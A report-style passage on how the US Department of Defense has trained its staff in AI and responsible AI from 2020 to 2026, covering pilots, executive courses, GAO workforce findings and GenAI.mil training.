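| 2024 | Defense Acquisition University credential | No figure found | DoD's responsible AI mandate | Exam, no pass rates found |
| From December 2025 | GenAI.mil training | Open to all staff, no figure for learners | None found | None found |

### From 84 places to "thousands"

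The Education Strategy's first pilot was for people who buy AI or write the requirements for it. Mark Esper, then secretary of defense, announced it on September 9, 2020, and said trainees would learn to apply "AI and data science skills to our operations", according to Chagoya (2020), in *Naval Postgraduate School Data Science, AI Certificate Programs Support Workforce Development*. The JAIC was to develop the course with the Naval Postgraduate School and the Defense Acquisition University, DoD's school for acquisition staff. The plan for the six-week course included AI ethics, which could have taken anywhere from a single afternoon to several days.

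Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD Pushes Ahead on Training, Global Norms for Artificial Intelligence* reported that Esper also said that month that DoD would extend the Champions program to every Component over the coming year. Four months later, Patel was still planning the second pilot, which Nextgov expected in spring 2021. There is no clear public record that this pilot or any other Champions cohort followed the first. The closest thing to a successor is the training Hicks ordered for the Responsible AI Working Council in 2021, which reused the course for a small group of officials. Esper's timetable was far too optimistic, though the program may have continued inside DoD without announcements.

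General AI education grew much faster. DefenseScoop's *JAIC piloting artificial intelligence education for DOD* reported that by February 2022 the JAIC had pilots for "thousands" of employees, ranging from seminars for generals to coding bootcamps. One group had just started an "AI 101" course with MIT. Greg Allen, the JAIC's head of policy and strategy, predicted that "hundreds of thousands of folks" would eventually get some form of AI training. His forecast depended on other institutions, such as the Defense Acquisition University, taking over the lesson plans. The JAIC hoped they would do so by 2023. Even 300,000 trainees would be about a tenth of DoD's nearly 3 million people.

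These pilots included some responsible AI content. The Department of Defense's September 2022 fact sheet describes a responsible AI component for each archetype, with its breadth and depth adjusted to the role. JAIC's *Education & Training* page also listed a course sheet for Employ AI, the archetype for end users. The Education Strategy's learning outcomes for end users had left out ethics, but the JAIC seems to have corrected this when it designed the courses. The fact sheet gives no hours or enrollment figures, so it isn't possible to say how much ethics anyone studied.

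The format probably mattered as well. MIT News reported that in the Air Force's pilot, technical staff could take a five-day course in person with a research scientist, while product managers and end users worked through online material at their own pace. Self-paced lessons are cheap and easy to fit around a job, but they are less suited to the case discussions that Patel had put at the center of the Champions course, because a soldier who disagrees with an example has nobody to discuss it with.

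### Courses for senior leaders

The CDAO's first executive course ran June 7–9, 2022, for about two dozen generals, admirals and senior civilians. The Naval Postgraduate School developed it with Stanford University and the Defense Innovation Unit. The school listed ethical considerations specific to DoD among the subjects, along with neural networks, program management and classified AI projects. Maj. Gen. Mark Slocum of the Air Force, who attended, praised the course for teaching AI "from the perspective of leadership".

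The course grew into a regular series. CDAO's *Talent and Workforce FY 2023 Training Catalog* (2023) lists 11 sessions between January and September 2023, some for generals and their equivalents and others for people one level down, such as colonels and Navy captains. Each took two or three days, plus three to eight hours of reading. Responsible AI appears in the last of six learning objectives, which is for participants to know about developments in the AI Ethical Principles and recognize where to apply them.

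The catalog doesn't list class sizes. If each of the 11 sessions had about as many people as the first course, together they would have reached roughly 260. That is a tiny part of DoD, but they decide whether their staff get time for training, so a good course could also benefit people who didn't attend. The course could have very little effect if the ethics part is a short talk between two technical ones.

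In October 2022, a "Lead AI" pilot course for commanders, senior enlisted personnel and civilian leaders drew more than 1,400 applicants for 200 places, according to the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator (2022), the Air Force's joint program with MIT. Enrollment was clearly limited more by the number of places than by lack of interest, although people who volunteer for an AI course are likely to be keener than their colleagues.

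### A library for everyone

In August 2022, the CDAO tested introductory AI material with about 1,200 people. MeriTalk reported that 91% of them said it broadened their understanding of AI and 97% found it relevant to their role. The U.S. Coast Guard cited the same percentages when it invited its own members to use the material.

This is a much larger group than the 15 champions, and DoD at least published the survey results. But people can feel they understand AI better after watching a well-made video and still be unable to spot a problem in an AI system. The published results also concern AI in general, so they don't show whether anyone learned about the ethical principles.

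The CDAO opened this kind of material to the whole department on November 16, 2023, as Digital On-Demand. Demarest reports in *Pentagon teams with MIT on artificial intelligence, big-data education* that military and civilian staff could use MIT's online learning library, which includes articles, videos, podcasts and e-books. Nearly everyone in DoD now had access to AI education, but access did not commit anyone to using it, so the number of people who finished a set of lessons would be a more useful figure.

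### Courses about responsible AI itself

Six months after Hicks signed the Pathway, its standard responsible AI curriculum did not yet exist. In CDAO's *RAI Chief Diane Staheli* (2022), a December interview, Staheli said her office was "looking to" develop a curriculum it could roll out across DoD. It would set a baseline for what AI courses teach people in different roles and offer more depth to those who wanted it.

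This seems to conflict with the fact sheet published three months earlier, which described responsible AI training for every archetype. But both could be true if each pilot had its own responsible AI lesson and there was no agreement on what all the lessons should cover.

Staheli also wanted to know whether the office's work was "having an impact", not just how many Pathway tasks were complete, and expected to have data to analyze after a year. DoD does not appear to have published any findings on whether the training had an impact.

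In October 2023, the training company FedLearn (2023) announced that the CDAO had hired it to develop and pilot two online courses on responsible AI for people in DoD's new AI and data work roles. The company promised assessments during the lessons to show whether participants were following the content, which was the most promising plan for measuring learning of the courses in the table. But the announcement is the vendor's own description of planned work, so it doesn't show that anyone took the courses. No CDAO account of the pilots or their results has turned up.

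In June 2026, the CDAO's public resource list included no responsible AI course. It did include fact sheets on the CDAO's executive courses and Digital On-Demand, and two versions of a Responsible AI Toolkit. A toolkit can help people who already know what they are looking for, but it doesn't replace training. The CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness* page still sends readers to the 2020 Education Strategy and MIT's general library. DoD keeps a lot of training on internal sites, so the FedLearn courses may well be there.

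AI risk and ethics specialists were one intended audience for the FedLearn courses. According to GAO, DoD created this work role (code 733) in September 2022, along with four others covering machine learning, testing, adoption and leadership. The role was an advance on the informal Champions program. But when GAO reported in December 2023, DoD had not yet decided what education and training the new roles required, so someone could have held the ethics role without taking a responsible AI course.

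The clearest example of training with a test is the 12-hour credential that DAU (2024) offered to people who buy or maintain AI, with or without a technical background. It covers DoD's responsible AI mandate, and students have to pass an exam. The exam is more demanding than a satisfaction survey, but it covers the whole credential, so passing it doesn't show that a student understood the part on responsible AI. Separate results for those questions would be useful.

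### Why DoD can't calculate its coverage

A count of trainees is hard to interpret without knowing how many people need the training. For example, 600 trained AI testers would be 60% of the total if DoD had 1,000 testers, but only 10% if it had 6,000. In December 2023, GAO found that DoD couldn't provide such a total because it could not fully identify its AI workforce.

GAO spent almost two years on the audit. It compared DoD's plans with federal and departmental rules on workforce planning. It also interviewed officials and collected documents from the five military services and six research and intelligence organizations. It chose those six partly for their strength in AI, so their views may not be typical of DoD, as GAO acknowledged. The main finding is still solid because it rests largely on the CDAO's own list of unfinished steps.

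The five work roles existed, but DoD still had to:

- load their codes into its personnel systems;
- decide which tasks and skills were essential to each role;
- set qualifications for the roles;
- update its workforce guidance;
- give the CDAO a vote on the board that approves work roles.

The CDAO had briefed other offices on what they might have to do, but it had not used its authority to assign them the work or set a timeline.

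Job titles were a poor substitute for the codes. Of the 93 civilians who said in an earlier JAIC survey that they did AI work, more than a quarter were operations researchers. Others included computer scientists, information technology specialists and meteorologists. The sample was small and not representative, but it shows how a training office that invited only computer scientists could miss most of the people it wanted to train. Some organizations had their own ways of identifying people with AI skills. For example, managers at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency could search personnel records for those skills, and the Air Force had six special identifiers for enlisted personnel with AI experience. These methods help the organizations that use them but don't provide a DoD-wide total.

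CDAO officials told GAO that they wanted to wait for the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, to finish its own work on classifying AI jobs. GAO disagreed because DoD's steps would take much longer than OPM's and could start immediately. OPM then missed its target date, which further weakened the case for waiting.

DoD partially agreed with GAO's recommendations. It argued that GAO had confused work roles with occupational series, the government-wide job categories such as data science, and had put some steps in the wrong order. GAO replied that it had followed official guidance and that DoD had not explained what GAO had confused. However, GAO removed specific examples from the recommendations so that DoD could choose its own steps. DoD also asked GAO to name the under secretary for personnel as a coordinating office, but GAO declined because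 the CDAO could already coordinate with that office.

DoD's distinction between occupation and work role is valid, since someone whose occupation is meteorologist can have an AI work role. But it doesn't explain why nobody had a deadline, and GAO had the stronger argument.

The missing total partly explains the lack of coverage figures, but only for specialist training. For a course open to everyone, the total is the number of people in DoD, and the missing figure is the number who completed the course.

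### What happened to GAO's recommendations

GAO gave this status for its three recommendations in September 2025:

| Recommendation | Status | DoD's plan from August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Assign responsibility for the remaining steps | Open | Finish by the end of March 2027 |
| Set a timeline for those steps | Open | Code the work roles by September 2026 |
| Make the civilian staffing plan consistent with DoD's other plans | Partially addressed | Updated plan already complete |

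DoD had given GAO no further information since August 2024, and GAO's page showed no newer status in August 2026. The third recommendation also affects the count. The staffing plan still used "innovation workforce" and "digital talent", which include other staff as well as AI staff, so two offices counting "digital talent" could easily count different people.

The CDAO's page *DoW Digital Workforce* gives another target, to code half of DoD's total force in its personnel and manpower systems during 2025. The page doesn't report whether the CDAO met this target. If it did, DoD should now be able to produce much better training figures than it has published so far. The September 2026 deadline for coding the AI work roles has also passed, and DoD hasn't publicly announced that it met it.

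### GenAI.mil and the changes since 2025

DoD launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 and offered free training on it to all employees. The CDAO said the sessions were meant to build people's confidence in using AI and help them realize its potential. Confidence is useful to someone who has avoided AI, but the Pathway had aimed for "justified confidence", which a user lacks if they trust a chatbot's summary of a regulation without checking it.

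The training continued as DoD added more tools. In February 2026, when ChatGPT joined the platform, the Department of War promised "comprehensive training" to help all personnel use it in daily work. By September, each tool had live and on-demand sessions, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd* describes local workshops that went further, with packed sessions on writing prompts, AI agents and model behavior at an Air Force base. Lessons on model behavior could teach people about errors and bias, though the article's emphasis is on getting work done.

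The Education Strategy called for training end users when their tools arrived. GenAI.mil became available to about 3 million people at once, and Secretary Pete Hegseth told them to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately". More than 1.6 million had used the platform by late June 2026, according to the CDAO (2026). This is the largest figure in the record, but it is a count of users, some of whom may never have opened a lesson. Following the strategy's approach would have meant requiring a short lesson at the first login.

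DoD could report on this through an existing process. The Department of War (2026) made GenAI.mil a priority project in its January AI strategy, and the leaders of priority projects have to show progress to the deputy secretary every month. GenAI.mil's monthly updates could include the number of users who had completed training and the share who passed a few questions on responsible use.

Some training has become compulsory, as in the Marine Corps. In November 2026, DoD also made AI a "fundamental requirement" in training for cybersecurity staff (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*). Cybersecurity is a good place to start because DoD already uses work roles to help identify its cyber staff, so it should be able to work out what share of them have completed the training. It still can't do this for AI staff.

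Responsible AI has had less support. Oliverio reported that most posts in the office that oversees it were still empty in February 2026, the same month that CDAO officials counted 378 uses of AI across DoD. In October, GAO recommended that the CDAO address these staffing needs and define how often its responsible AI forum should meet and who does what. It also asked Congress to consider ordering DoD to carry out earlier recommendations on related AI issues. With so few people in the oversight office, the Components will probably have to write most of their responsible AI lessons themselves.
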